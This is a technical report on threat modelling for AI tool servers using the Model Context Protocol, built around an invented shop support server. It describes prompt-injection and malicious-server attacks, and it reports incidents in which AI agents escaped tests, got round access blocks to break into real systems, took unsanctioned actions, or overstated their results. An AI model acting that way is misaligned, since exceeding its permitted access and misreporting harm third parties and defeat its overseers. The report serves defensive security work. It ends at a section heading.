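# Threat modelling for malicious calls to AI tool servers

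## How tool servers work and what counts as a malicious call

A tool server is a program that offers functions (tools) for AI applications to call. A language model on its own produces only text, but through a tool server it can search a database, send a payment or write a file. AI applications usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for communication between AI-driven services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits and over 950 servers in the directory of Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

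A tool server acts on requests, but it has to refuse some of them. The caller is whoever or whatever determines a request. It is often a model working for an honest user, but it can also be a model that an attacker has misled, client software that an attacker controls, or a person typing requests by hand without a model. Threat modelling means working out in advance what such a caller could do and what would stop it.

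Take the support server of an online shop (the shop and all its figures are invented). The server holds 200,000 customer records and serves 60 support staff, each of whom handles 40 tickets in an eight-hour shift with the help of an AI assistant. It offers five tools:

- `search_orders` finds orders.
- `read_customer` returns a customer's record.
- `issue_refund` sends money back to a customer.
- `export_report` writes a report to a file whose name the caller supplies.
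- `fetch_attachment` downloads whatever sits at a web address (URL) that the caller supplies.

### The path of one call

Suppose a customer complains that a mug arrived broken, and a staff member asks the assistant to refund the order. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) would call the assistant the host, which is the AI application that runs the model, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. The host creates clients, software components that each communicate with exactly one server. If the assistant also connected to the shop's email, it would run a second client for that connection.

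The client first requests the list of tools from the support server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host gives the model this list along with the conversation. The model reads the staff member's request and the ticket, selects `issue_refund` and writes the arguments. The client then sends the tool name and arguments to the server as a request.

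Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this arrangement as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke tools based on its own reading of the situation. The specification recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny a call (it uses SHOULD rather than MUST). Any such approval takes place in the host, and the request the client sends has no standard field to record it.

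When the call arrives, the server runs its code for `issue_refund`, which contacts the shop's payment system. The server uses its own credential, because the security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbid it to pass a client's token through to another service. Every refund request therefore reaches the payment system under the support server's identity, whoever made the original request. This makes a tool server an obvious candidate for what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

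The result goes back to the model, which uses it to write a reply. If the call fails, for example because the refund exceeds the order's value, the server should give the reason in the result so that the model can correct the call and retry. A hostile caller can use the same information to correct its own calls. The server can also request more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached, so an attacker who controls the client can forge the confirmation.

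### What the request contains

Over HTTP, the protocol of the web, the refund request looks like this. The layout follows the example in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), with the shop's invented values filled in:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer <access-token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
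Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ShopAssistant", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
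    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the braces are headers, and the part within the braces is the body, in the JSON data format. Several parties contributed to it.

| Part of the request | Who chooses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `name` and `arguments` inside `params` | The model, from what it has read | Selects the tool and the details of the refund |
| `jsonrpc`, `id`, `method` | The client | Fixes the message format, matches the reply to the request, states the kind of operation |
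| `protocolVersion`, `clientCapabilities` | The client | Declares the protocol revision and the optional features the client supports |
| `clientInfo` | The client, about itself | Gives a name and version for display and logs |
| `Content-Type`, `Accept` | The client | Declares the data formats it sends and can receive |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | The client, copying from the body | Lets services along the way route the request without opening the body |
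| `Authorization` | The authorization server issues the token; the client attaches it | Shows what the bearer may do |

The server's developer also has some influence, since the input schema determines which arguments exist and their types. But the table describes an honest call. A person with a valid token and a command line can write everything else in the request themselves. The client's name does not help detect this, because the protocol does not verify `clientInfo`, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview* (2026) states that implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. Only the token comes from someone other than the caller, and it is optional because MCP does not require servers to use authorization.

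Any server that processes the body of a call must compare it with the copied headers and reject a mismatch. Many organisations put a gateway, a service that checks and records calls, in front of their tool servers, and a gateway may read only the headers. Without the comparison, a caller could write `search_orders` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, and the gateway would approve a search while the server issued a refund.

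The request deliberately omits the conversation. One of the Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the support server cannot tell whether an employee asked for a refund or a line of text in a ticket led the model to request it.

### Local and remote servers

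MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the client launches a local server as a subprocess on the same machine. The client writes messages to the server's standard input, a text channel provided by the operating system, and reads replies from its standard output. Each message takes one line and has no headers. The server takes its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it receives at launch, and the OAuth-based authorization scheme described below does not apply. A subprocess normally runs with the rights of the user who started it, so a call that exceeds the tool's intended limits may be able to access any file that user can open.

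A remote server is an independent process with a web address, and many clients can use it at once. Each message is a separate HTTP request. Anyone who can reach the address can try to send one, and authentication is again recommended but not required. The shop's server is remote, since 60 people share it.

Some developers run an HTTP server on their own machine. A hostile web page open in the user's browser can use DNS rebinding, a trick with domain names, to send requests to a server that its owner thought was private. The Model Context Protocol requires HTTP servers to check the header that identifies the web page behind a request, and recommends that a local server accept connections only from its own machine.

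The revision of 28 July 2026 changed the information a server has about a request when it arrives. Under the previous revision, a client opened with a handshake in which it declared its version and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to repeat on every later request. In the release candidate notes, a single self-contained request replaces both the handshake and the session identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol is now stateless, meaning that a server must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish who the client is or what it supports.

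The change was made mostly for operational reasons, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. For security, it means the server has to assess each request on its own. A thousand lookups in a row arrive as unrelated messages, and only records that the server or a gateway keeps will show that they form a series. When a task needs memory, such as a half-finished report, the server can issue a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument on later calls. A caller can alter this identifier as easily as any other argument.

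### Tokens, scopes and prompt injection

An access token is a credential sent with a request that shows what the sender is allowed to do. MCP gets its tokens through OAuth, the web's common framework for letting software act on a person's behalf. The staff member signs in at an authorization server and approves the assistant's access, and the client receives a token to attach to every HTTP request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies the token therefore has the same access as the staff member until it expires or someone revokes it.

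A token's audience is the service that the authorization server issued it for. If tokens weren't limited to their audience, an attacker could take a token meant for one service and use it at another, which Jones and Hardt call token redirect. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them. For example, the support server should reject a token issued for the shop's email.

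A scope is a named permission that the token carries, such as `orders:read` or `refunds:write`. If the assistant calls `issue_refund` with only the `orders:read` scope, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes it requires. The operator of the authorization server defines the scopes, which can be broad. For example, a scope for reading customer records does not by itself limit which records the assistant can read, or how many it can read in a given period.

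In a prompt injection attack on a model, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a support ticket, a web page or the output of another tool, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no reliable barrier between them. In the shop, a ticket might include an instruction to look up a different customer and put that person's address in the reply. A model that complies becomes a hijacked agent and calls `read_customer` with the employee's valid token.

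The planted text can even be in a tool's description. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to extract the user's messages from the trusted server, which received the requests from its usual client.

### The four questions of a threat model

A threat model for a tool server sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it, how they could do so, and what would stop them. The shop's assets include its customer records, the money that `issue_refund` can send, the files on the server's disk and any other machines the server can reach. The callers who might attack them range from a hijacked assistant to a former employee with an old token. The model then goes through the tools one by one to list possible attacks, and names a particular check for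 each attack. Naming the checks is mainly useful for finding attacks that nobody has a check for.

Under the third question, hostile calls divide according to whether they need a flaw in the server.

A malformed call has arguments that exploit a flaw in the server's code. For example, `export_report` expects a file name. If the code joins that name to the path of the reports folder without checking it, a name containing the symbols for "go up one folder" can place a file elsewhere on the disk. The NSA guidance lists a more serious case from real deployments, in which open-source MCP agents executed unsanitised tool parameters and attackers used a legitimate interface to run commands of their choice. The Model Context Protocol specification uses "malformed" more narrowly, for requests that lack a required field, which a server must reject. The dangerous file name would pass that check, and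 would also satisfy an input schema that requires only a string.

Well-formed abuse is a valid, authorised call that serves a harmful purpose. Suppose someone obtains an employee's token and calls `read_customer` for each customer in turn. Every request has a correct format, a genuine token, a sufficient scope and a real customer number. An employee who looks up one record per ticket reads 40 in a shift, so copying all 200,000 records would take one employee 5,000 shifts. A script making one call a second would take about 56 hours. The script's calls differ from the employee's in their number and in how the results are used, but each request looks the same on its own.

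The NSA guidance describes a real case involving the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users gave the server's tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it in a public repository, using reads and writes that the user had authorised in advance.

A developer can block an attack that uses malformed calls, whoever the caller is, by fixing the code it exploits. Well-formed abuse involves no bug to fix, so the server's owner has to decide how much access each caller needs and therefore how much exposure to accept. Exposure is the most harm that one hostile caller could do with the access it holds. In the shop as described, where the scope is the only limit, the exposure from a single employee's token includes all 200,000 records, although the job requires only about 40 a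 day.

Some calls fall between the two. `fetch_attachment` accepts any valid URL, including the address of an administration page on the shop's internal network. If the developer meant the tool to fetch only files that customers had uploaded, the missing check is a flaw in the code. If nobody decided where the tool may fetch from, the server is working as built, and the gap is in the threat model.

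## Why the protocols assumed a well-behaved caller

MCP began as a way for programmers to connect tools on their own computers to an AI application they already used. In that setting, one person runs the server, makes the requests and owns the data, so the server has nobody to defend against. Many of the weaknesses a hostile caller can exploit today stem from this starting point, although the designers included some protections in the first version.

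### What MCP took from earlier tools

Two Anthropic engineers started work on the protocol in July 2024. In Latent Space's April 2025 interview, *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, they say it began with one engineer's frustration at copying text between Claude's desktop application, which could not reach his files, and his code editor, which could. They also saw a general problem with connecting applications to services one by one. Connecting 10 applications to 50 services this way takes up to 500 connectors, whereas a shared protocol needs only 60 implementations, one for each application and service.

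The Language Server Protocol (LSP) had already solved this problem for code editors. Before LSP, the developers of each editor had to write their own support for each programming language. With LSP, that support sits in a separate program, a language server, which any editor can use. The MCP designers took the JSON-RPC message format and two-way messaging from LSP. They wanted to innovate in what servers offer to applications and to be "boring" about the rest.

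An editor normally starts a language server on the programmer's own machine and sends it requests based on what the programmer types, so there is little reason to distrust them. It seems likely that MCP inherited this trust from LSP along with the message format, since MCP clients start local servers in the same way. This is an inference, because MCP's designers discuss LSP as a pattern for connecting software and never as a security model.

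Function calling, the other obvious ancestor, is a feature of model APIs. The model returns a function's name and arguments, and the application runs the function. The application's developer usually writes or selects the functions too, so one party controls both the caller and the functions. MCP moved these functions into separate programs that other people's applications can call, so the author of a tool server may not know who is calling it.

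ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, came closer to today's remote tool servers. A company described its web API in the OpenAPI format, and ChatGPT called that API over the internet. Plugin developers could require an OAuth sign-in. The MCP designers considered OpenAPI descriptions too granular for language models and built their own format. At launch, MCP had no equivalent of the OAuth sign-in.

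### A local server, an attentive user and an obedient model

When asked about authentication for local servers, the designers answered that on your own machine "you can do whatever you want anyway". This is reasonable as long as the user already has all the server's permissions. But the launch version also let developers deploy servers that clients reached over HTTP. Latent Space's *One Year of MCP* calls the early protocol a "local-only experiment", which fits how people used it better than what it permitted.

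The designers placed the main safeguard in the host. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and adds that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's rules the word is binding only in capitals. The page on tools used SHOULD for human approval at launch and still does. A host that calls tools without asking the user therefore departs from a stated principle but breaks no formal requirement.

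In the interview, the designers say that the client application, and by extension the user, should be in full control of everything that happens through MCP. This means the caller's side decides whether a call is acceptable. The shop's support server would therefore rely on software it cannot inspect, running on 60 employees' computers, and on those employees reading each prompt before they click.

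The remaining assumption is that the model's understanding of its context will agree with the user's prompts. In the launch version, the model invokes tools according to its "contextual understanding and the user's prompts", but a support ticket with planted instructions is enough to make the two conflict.

The designers also advised server authors to return raw data and let the model pick out what it needs. This is convenient when the caller is honest, but it gives a hostile caller more data than the task requires. If `read_customer` returns the whole record when a ticket needs only a delivery date, a hijacked agent gets an address and a telephone number on every call.

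### What each revision changed on authorization

The launch version of the Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol. Its designers acknowledged the gap, invited suggestions and allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own arrangements. They moved slowly because features are easy to add to a protocol but hard to remove without breaking existing software.

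The table lists the five revisions so far. Its last two rows follow Model Context Protocol's official changelogs, published for November 2025 and updated for July 2026 in *Key Changes* (2026).

| Revision | Change to authorization | Consequence for a hostile caller |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No framework | Meets only the checks that the server's developer invented |
| 2025-03-26 | First framework, optional and for HTTP servers only, using a draft of OAuth 2.1; local servers take credentials from their environment | Needs a valid token at servers that adopt the framework |
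| 2025-06-18 | Separates the tool server from the authorization server; clients must name the server they want a token for | Finds it harder to use one service's token at another |
| 2025-11-25 | Adds step-up authorization, which grants a further scope only when an operation first needs it; adds new ways to discover authorization servers and register clients | May hold fewer scopes at the moment of the attack |
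| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check the issuer of a sign-in response if it names one, and must not reuse their credentials at another authorization server | Little direct effect, since these rules mainly protect clients |

The main example in Model Context Protocol's March 2025 framework had the tool server issue its own tokens, though the framework also allowed a separate authorization server. Companies generally already have a central sign-in service and do not want every tool server to run another. According to the Latent Space notes, the March version was not ready for enterprises, and the June revision fixed this. A contributor to the revision, writing on den.dev, describes a "clean separation" of roles and credits a collaboration that included Microsoft and the identity company Okta.

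Some early choices favoured easy connection over knowing the caller. The March and June versions recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client obtain an identifier from an authorization server without involving the user. Clients may not know all possible servers in advance, and manual registration would create friction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). However, an identifier obtained this way is weak evidence of who made the client. The July 2026 revision deprecates the method but keeps it for compatibility with older authorization servers.

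The newest rules deal with the "mix-up" attack, in which a client that uses several authorization servers is tricked into sending one server's sign-in code to another. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) notes that the attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. The fix is incomplete for now because authorization servers are advised, but not required, to include their names in their responses, and clients won't have to reject responses without a name until some future version.

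Authorization has stayed optional in every revision that includes it. Servers also take time to adopt new revisions. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. Anyone modelling threats to a particular server needs to check which revision in the table it implements.

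### Whether the designers considered malicious callers

The launch version of Model Context Protocol already took hostile callers into account. Its security section required servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of tool calls and sanitize their outputs. These four duties are marked MUST, while those for clients, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, are marked only SHOULD. The same four duties appear in the protocol's March 2025 page on tools and, word for word, in the November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

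So from its first revision, the specification placed stricter requirements on servers than on clients. But that revision named no attacker, set no limits, described no method for access control, and gave servers no standard way to identify callers.

The shop's 60 employees each look up 40 customers a day, or 2,400 in total. If the server can't tell callers apart, it can only cap the total. A script that used all 2,400 lookups every day would copy all 200,000 records in about 83 days and lock out every employee while it ran. A server that can identify callers could cap each one at 40 lookups a day, and the same theft through one account would then take 5,000 days.

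The practical advice of the time also worked against the four duties. In the interview, the designers recommend building a first server in about half an hour and mention that Claude wrote many of the official example servers. This was a good way to win over developers, but a server built in half an hour for its author's own use probably has no rate limit, and the protocol doesn't stop the author from later putting it on a network.

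People who call MCP insecure tend to conflate what the protocol omitted, what it left to implementers, and what no protocol of this kind could enforce.

The protocol's clearest omission is the origin of a request, so the server cannot tell whether it came from the user or from planted text. The protocol also has no general protection against replay, in which a captured or duplicated message is sent again. According to NSA guidance, MCP does not ensure that repeating an operation has no further effect, so if the shop's server receives the same refund request twice, only its own code can prevent a second payment. The lack of authentication at launch is a milder omission, because the designers had openly postponed it.

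The protocol left the four server duties and audit records to implementers. It also left them to decide how a host checks the identity of its own users, which Model Context Protocol lists as "a host concern, not a protocol concern" in the scope of one of its interest groups. Such delegation is normal, since a standard for all tools cannot set a limit based on one shop employee's need for 40 records a day. The designers took the same view of fine-grained permissions. When interviewers asked about limiting an assistant to certain emails, the designers saw a potential need but wanted practical examples before adding anything.

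The launch specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", referring chiefly to user consent and control over data. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) still contained that sentence a year later. MCP cannot enforce these principles because a compromised client could fill in any field that recorded approval. The server could trust such a field only if something outside the client's control had signed it.

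A later decision suggests that the maintainers do consider callers who try to see data they shouldn't. An experimental feature for long-running work let a client ask a server to list its tasks. The maintainers removed this request when they removed sessions, because without sessions a server could no longer safely limit the list to tasks the client was allowed to see.

### The dispute over starting local servers

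In April 2026, a disagreement between Anthropic and the security company OX Security tested the old assumptions. It concerned how an application starts a local server, which happens before any tool call. The application reads a command from a configuration entry and runs it on the machine.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes how OX's researchers came across the problem while examining GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users enter the command for starting their own MCP server. The machine ran any command they entered. If the command did not start an MCP server, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run. The researchers first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, a company that builds software for AI agents, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP software kits. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls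 it "an architectural design decision" rather than an ordinary coding error. According to OX Security's technical account, the official kits behave this way in every programming language.

LangChain and Anthropic both replied that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic did not accept it as a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. Anthropic later updated its security policy. ITPro reports that the new policy advises caution with MCP adapters, especially those that start local servers, and makes developers responsible for securing their own code.

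Anthropic's answer holds for the case MCP was designed for. A programmer who edits a configuration file on a laptop could type the same command into a terminal, so an attacker in that position gains nothing. The answer fails when a company runs the application as a web service and lets customers fill in the configuration. The customer then writes a command that runs on the company's machine, and the permission Anthropic relies on comes from the attacker. OX reports running commands this way on six live services of companies with paying customers.

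Who should fix it is harder to say. A web service that passes strangers' text to a command launcher has a flaw of its own, and its developers can remove it without waiting for Anthropic. OX's reply is that tens of thousands of developers will not each discover the danger for themselves, and that a change in the official kits would protect all of them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a personal blog, lists four changes that OX proposed:

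- replacing free-form commands with entries from a fixed manifest
- blocking high-risk programs by default
- requiring developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can contain variable parts
- having marketplaces demand signed security manifests from verified developers

The "dangerous mode" switch looks like the best tradeoff. It would barely affect laptop use, and it would make web service developers stop at the right moment. A list of blocked programs is weaker protection, because many harmless-looking programs can start others.

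OX cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 exposed servers. These figures may overstate exposure, because downloads include repeated and automated installations, and a machine is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command. The researchers' 30-plus disclosures and 10 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical, are better evidence that developers keep making the same mistake.

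### The NSA's diagnosis

A month later, the NSA concluded that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The agency compared MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible and underspecified designs gave implementers freedom but left them unsure how to use them safely. In the agency's view, the security of an MCP system depends much more on its builders' discipline than on the protocol's guarantees.

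The dates support the first part of this claim. MCP went four months without any authorization framework, and OpenAI and Google had both announced support for MCP by the April 2025 interview. The version described in the Latent Space notes as fit for enterprises came in June. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monthly downloads of the software kits had quadrupled that year. The NSA also finds that many implementations omit authentication entirely, but it gives no count.

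The guidance is less convincing when it claims that MCP reverses a familiar pattern because servers query data and execute actions for clients. Web services have always done this, and a tool call is an ordinary request from a client. The idea of a reversal better fits "sampling", a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. The July revision deprecates sampling and lets servers send requests to a client only while processing one of that client's requests.

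The NSA assessed the November 2025 version, and the July revision addresses some of its other complaints. For example, the NSA warned about stolen session identifiers, and the protocol no longer uses session identifiers. However, a stolen bearer token still works, and authentication is still optional.

### Research on malicious servers and on malicious callers

Much of the academic work on MCP studies servers that attack their users, rather than malicious callers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) calls malicious servers "a primary threat" to the MCP ecosystem and reports that such attacks take little effort. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, gives the examples of a calculator tool that becomes malicious after an attacker takes over its maintainer's account, and a server whose expired web address an attacker buys.

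Even research on clients tends to treat them as targets of attack. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven clients against tool descriptions containing planted instructions and found that five had no static checks on what servers sent them. It describes the security evaluation of MCP clients as largely unexplored. When the designers raised the question of trust in the 2025 interview, they also focused on the risk from servers, asking how users could tell which ones were safe.

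Some papers do consider hostile callers. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which sorts threats by where a defence belongs, includes servers that reveal file paths in their responses and local servers that accept connections from too wide a network. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) addresses the caller directly, using the term "caller identity confusion". Its examples include a server for Git, the version-control system, that neither authenticated its callers nor cleaned their input before running commands, so any program that could reach the tool could supply any arguments.

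Five papers are too few to represent a field, but the tilt towards malicious servers is plausible because poisoned tool descriptions are a new problem that came with language models, whereas web developers have defended servers against hostile requests for decades. Most of what they learned applies to malformed calls and stolen tokens, but it applies less well to a hijacked agent, whose calls look like an honest employee's. Studies of malicious servers help explain how an agent gets hijacked, but they mostly don't address how the next server it calls should respond.

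## Identifying who could be making the call

The possible callers of the shop's support server are easier to list if you follow a request from the text that prompted it to the money or data it reaches and ask at each step who could interfere. Some of these callers send requests that look exactly like an honest employee's.

### The support server's trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where information or control passes between parties that have no automatic reason to trust each other. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* divides an MCP system into five components for this purpose: the host with its client, the model, the tool server, the data stores behind it and the authorization server. In the shop, four boundaries between these components matter for hostile calls:

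- Customers' text reaches the model inside the host. Anyone who can open a ticket can put words in front of the model without having an account on the support server, and the server has no view of this boundary.
- Requests pass from 60 employees' computers to the server. The access token is the only part of a request that someone other than the caller vouches for.
- The authorization server vouches for who signed in and what they may do. An attacker who controls it, or who knows an employee's password, can obtain tokens that are genuine in every respect.
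- The support server passes work on to the payment system, the customer database, the disk and the internal network. It does this under its own identity, so those systems cannot repeat the check on the original caller.

Because of the last boundary, the support server is the final component that can refuse a refund based on who requested it.

Descriptions of MCP often rank components by how much the user should trust them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the host first, then the client, then servers, which deserve only conditional trust, and outside services last. This order makes sense for a user deciding which servers to install, but it misleads someone defending a server, because the server is least able to check the components ranked as most trusted.

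### The hostile callers

The table lists who could send the support server a harmful request. The shop has its own server, so the row for another tenant covers a different case, in which a supplier runs one server for several shops. The last two rows apply mainly to servers on an employee's or developer's own machine.

| Caller | What it controls | Credentials it holds | What the server sees | Defence it has already defeated |
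|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | The tool and arguments, through planted text | The employee's token, which the client attaches | A normal request from the assistant | The model's judgement, and any approval prompt in the host |
| Agent exceeding its instructions, with no outside attacker | The tool, the arguments and what to try after a refusal | The employee's token, plus any credential it comes across | A normal request, perhaps after several refusals | The model's training and instructions, and any approval prompt |
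| Authorised person bypassing the AI application | The whole request | Their own token | A valid token and whatever client name the person typed | Every check in the host |
| Compromised client | The whole request, including forged confirmations | Every token the client stores | A normal request from the usual computer | The security of that computer, and every check in the host |
| Thief with a stolen token | The whole request | One employee's token, until it expires or someone revokes it | A valid token, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address | The protection of the stored token, and every check in the host |
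| Another tenant | The whole request | A valid token for its own shop | A valid token alongside another shop's record numbers or state handles | None, since it is a paying customer |
| Local process | The whole message | Often none, but it runs under a user's account | A connection from the same machine | The machine's login |
| Web page in a user's browser | Whatever the browser will send for it | None of its own | A request with a header naming the page | The private network, because the browser is already inside it |

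The last column helps prevent the common mistake of counting a defence against one caller as a defence against another. The assistant's approval prompt may well stop a hijacked agent if the employee reads it, but it does nothing against a thief with a stolen token, because the thief never runs the assistant. If "user approves refunds" is the only check listed for `issue_refund`, the threat model covers at most two of the eight rows.

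A tenant already has legitimate access to the server, so only the separation between customers inside it keeps the tenant from other customers' data. This separation does fail in practice. A bug in the MCP server of Asana, which makes project management software, exposed data across different customers' instances, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025).

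The web page is the easiest of these callers to recognise because browsers add an Origin header that identifies where the page came from. The Model Context Protocol clarified in November 2025 that servers must reject requests that have an invalid Origin header with HTTP status 403. This check works only on browsers, since a local process can omit or forge the header. A developer who needs to keep out other programs on the same machine must also require a credential.

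Many servers don't require authentication. Errico and colleagues cite the security company Knostic, which counted more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. Most of the table is irrelevant to those servers because anyone who finds the address can call them.

### Three adversary types from the research literature

Errico and colleagues sort the adversaries in MCP deployments into three types. Content injection adversaries can write to something the agent reads, such as a ticket, an email or a shared document, but they cannot reach the agent or change its settings. Supply chain adversaries publish tool servers that users install, or take over servers that users already trust. The third type is the helpful agent itself, which becomes an "inadvertent adversary" while pursuing a legitimate task.

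The paper distinguishes the inadvertent agent from software bugs and misconfigurations. A bug contradicts the program's logic, and a misconfiguration exposes capabilities that the operators never meant to grant. The inadvertent agent makes well-formed calls and follows the policies it has, but it combines the calls in a way that leaks data or bypasses a safeguard. It might reveal a password while debugging, use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do, or look for another route when something blocks it.

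In the shop, an employee might ask the assistant why some refunds are failing. The assistant could read 500 customer records to look for a pattern and then use `export_report` to save them in a folder that the whole company can open. This would expose the customers' details to staff who shouldn't see them, even though every call was valid and nobody had attacked anything.

These types describe where an attack starts, so they only partly match a list of callers. Content injection produces the hijacked agent. A supply chain adversary can also produce one by planting instructions in a tool's description or results. The same adversary can steal tokens, because a malicious local server runs with the user's permissions and can read credentials stored on the machine.

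The scheme leaves out anyone who deliberately sends harmful requests with their own access. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) does list insiders who misuse legitimate MCP agents or servers to reach confidential data. A shop with 60 support staff and some turnover should probably take insiders at least as seriously as the newer kinds of caller.

Errico and colleagues also offer a quick test of how much an attacker would gain from hijacking a particular agent. They borrow the term "lethal trifecta" from the programmer Simon Willison for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can use it to steal that data. The shop's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads customer records, reads tickets and writes replies to customers.

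### Evidence that such callers exist

In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents made hostile requests to real systems. The published accounts describe attacks on networks, websites and a code-hosting platform, but none on an MCP tool server. They are therefore better evidence of what callers will do than of how well tool servers withstand attacks.

The first concerns people who used an agent to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese state-sponsored, used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers' own framework used MCP servers to give Claude its tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also found that Claude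 often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models obtained limited private data and full control of one Hugging Face server, and that no human directed them to do so. They exploited weaknesses in package-management software and in Hugging Face's own platform, not in a tool protocol.

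A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent got in without an account or password through the portal's public reporting interface, an ordinary web service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

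The delay in discovering the intrusion is more worrying than the damage. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and the agency's own systems had not raised an alarm when OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 83 days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

The remaining case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and its post does not mention a tool protocol.

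The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. This is not the chance that an AI assistant misbehaves, because the rate differed between models and the runs were not independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

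The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. OpenAI likewise says the configurations did not reflect ordinary deployment. The Hugging Face incident also took place under reduced safeguards, in a test where OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and these incidents do not show how often it would occur in a shop assistant with five tools.

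The Services Australia case is the closest to ordinary use. The agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards, but its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. It started with a legitimate source of statistics and, when the portal blocked it, found a way around the block.

The incidents suggest that the inadvertent agent described by Errico and colleagues is too mild for a threat model in late 2026. That agent makes well-formed calls within the system's design, but the agents at Hugging Face and Services Australia exploited software flaws, and those at Hugging Face also used credentials they had found on the internet. A threat model should therefore assume that an agent exceeding its instructions may also send malformed calls, even when no attacker is involved.

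### Why the server often cannot tell callers apart

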